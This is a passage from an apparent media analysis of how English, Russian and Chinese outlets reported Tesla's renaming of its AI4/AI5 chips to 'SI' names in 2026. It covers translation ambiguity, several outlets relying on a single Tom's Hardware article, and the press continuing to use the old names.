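About five and a half hours later, on the same day, the portal China.com published a shortened version of the story, credited to IT Home. It kept the word "seems" but added to the headline that the new naming rules "hint at future direction". IT Home had suggested only that Tesla might soon use the name on car screens and for later chips.

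Chinese readers were also less likely to notice the difference between the government's term and the researchers' term. IT Home translated "Super Intelligence" as 超级智能, which is also the usual Chinese word for superintelligence and the title of the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book. The English terms differ by a space and two capital letters. Chinese has neither, so readers have to work out from context whether "Tesla 超级智能" is a new label for AI or a claim to have built something far more capable.

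In Tom's Hardware, Anton Shilov covered the new roadmap, the 80-fold gain for SI6 and the redesign of Dojo 3 before mentioning the name in his third sentence. He wrote that Tesla had adopted "super intelligence" for its accelerators and that Musk was renaming SpaceXAI "for the same reason", but he had not yet given a reason beyond the adoption of the term.

The article's mention of Trump came from a post by an X user. The user was surprised by the new labels, "then remembered" that Trump wanted to replace the term, and concluded that Musk "may already be" embracing the idea. The user presented this as a guess, and it is a reasonable one, but it is not reporting on Tesla's motive.

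Journalists kept "AI" as the ordinary word for the technology and treated "SI" as Tesla's brand. Shilov's headline paired "AI accelerator roadmap" with "SI" branding, ServerNews wrote of "AI accelerators SI", and Kuai Keji also kept "AI accelerator".

### How much comes from one article

In November, stories appeared in English, Russian and Chinese within two days, but the Russian site ServerNews and the Chinese site Kuai Keji both worked from the Tom's Hardware story. Both repeated its TOPS estimate for SI6 and compared it with the same ratings for Nvidia's Rubin. ServerNews credited the calculation to Tom's Hardware. Kuai Keji named Tom's Hardware in its first line, then gave the estimate without further credit and added that "we" do not yet know which number formats SI6 supports. Readers who saw the figure on all three sites might wrongly think that each newsroom had confirmed it.

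Kuai Keji and ServerNews both left out the X user's guess about Trump. Kuai Keji's passage on the names in 凤凰网 closely resembles the X user's post. It gives the expected names, then mentions "the latest presentation", then gives the new names. It stops before the part about Trump, so its readers learned of the change without any explanation.

One journalist, Shilov, led with the chips rather than the name, and two sites kept his order. The three reports therefore reflect a single editorial decision and don't show that the industry press as a whole cared more about the chips. Shilov's choice was sensible, because an 80-fold gain matters more to people who follow hardware than a two-letter name change. None of IT Home, ServerNews and Kuai Keji quoted a named engineer or analyst on the new names.

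### Which names outlets used afterwards

Stories about the same chips from late November and early December used the old names.

| Outlet | Date (2026) | Subject | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TecStudio | 22 November | Musk's reply to a car owner | AI4, AI5 |
| Faisal, Paktechstan | 23 November | Musk's reply to a car owner | AI4, AI5 |
| IT Home on 凤凰网 | 25 November | Musk's reply to a car owner | AI4, AI5 |
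| The Information | Early December | Cancelled car chip | AI4.5 |
| EconoTimes | 3 December | AI5's performance | AI4, AI5 |
| IT Home on 新浪网 | 6 December | Tesla's shareholder meeting | AI4, AI5 |

IT Home reported the change in October, but four weeks later it was writing "AI5" again, without mentioning the new name.

The first three of these stories, however, are about a single reply by Musk on X, and EconoTimes also drew on what he said that day, so the stories are not independent evidence that the press rejected the new names. Musk used "AI4" in the reply, and a journalist who quotes it and then calls the chip "SI4" has to explain that the two are the same.

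According to IT Home's translation on 凤凰网, the owner who prompted the reply said his car had "AI3", a name he had made up for HW3. He had apparently extended the series backwards from AI4, much as ServerNews extended it forwards to SI9.

The Information had even less reason to switch to the new names. Tesla is not known to have renamed AI4.5, so the outlet would have had to invent the name "SI4.5" for a product that Tesla had reportedly just cancelled.

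Websites also have a practical reason to keep the familiar names, because readers use them to find earlier coverage. EconoTimes has topic pages for "AI4" and "AI5", and The Information filed its story under "ai5 chip" and "ai6 chip". Car buyers may have spent months searching for news of "AI5", and Faisal wrote his story for people wondering whether to wait for that chip before buying a Tesla.

The new names appeared mostly in stories about the manuals or the slides, where journalists were describing the new wording. Even there, they included the old names as a guide. ServerNews wrote "AI5 (now SI5)", and Kuai Keji once used all three names, "AI5/SI5/HW5".

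Tesla's previous renaming, from "HW4" to "AI4", suggests that the press may take much longer than a month to adopt the new names. Most of these outlets now use "AI4" without comment, but in November 2026, more than two years after that change, IT Home still told its readers on 凤凰网 that AI4 is "also called HW4".
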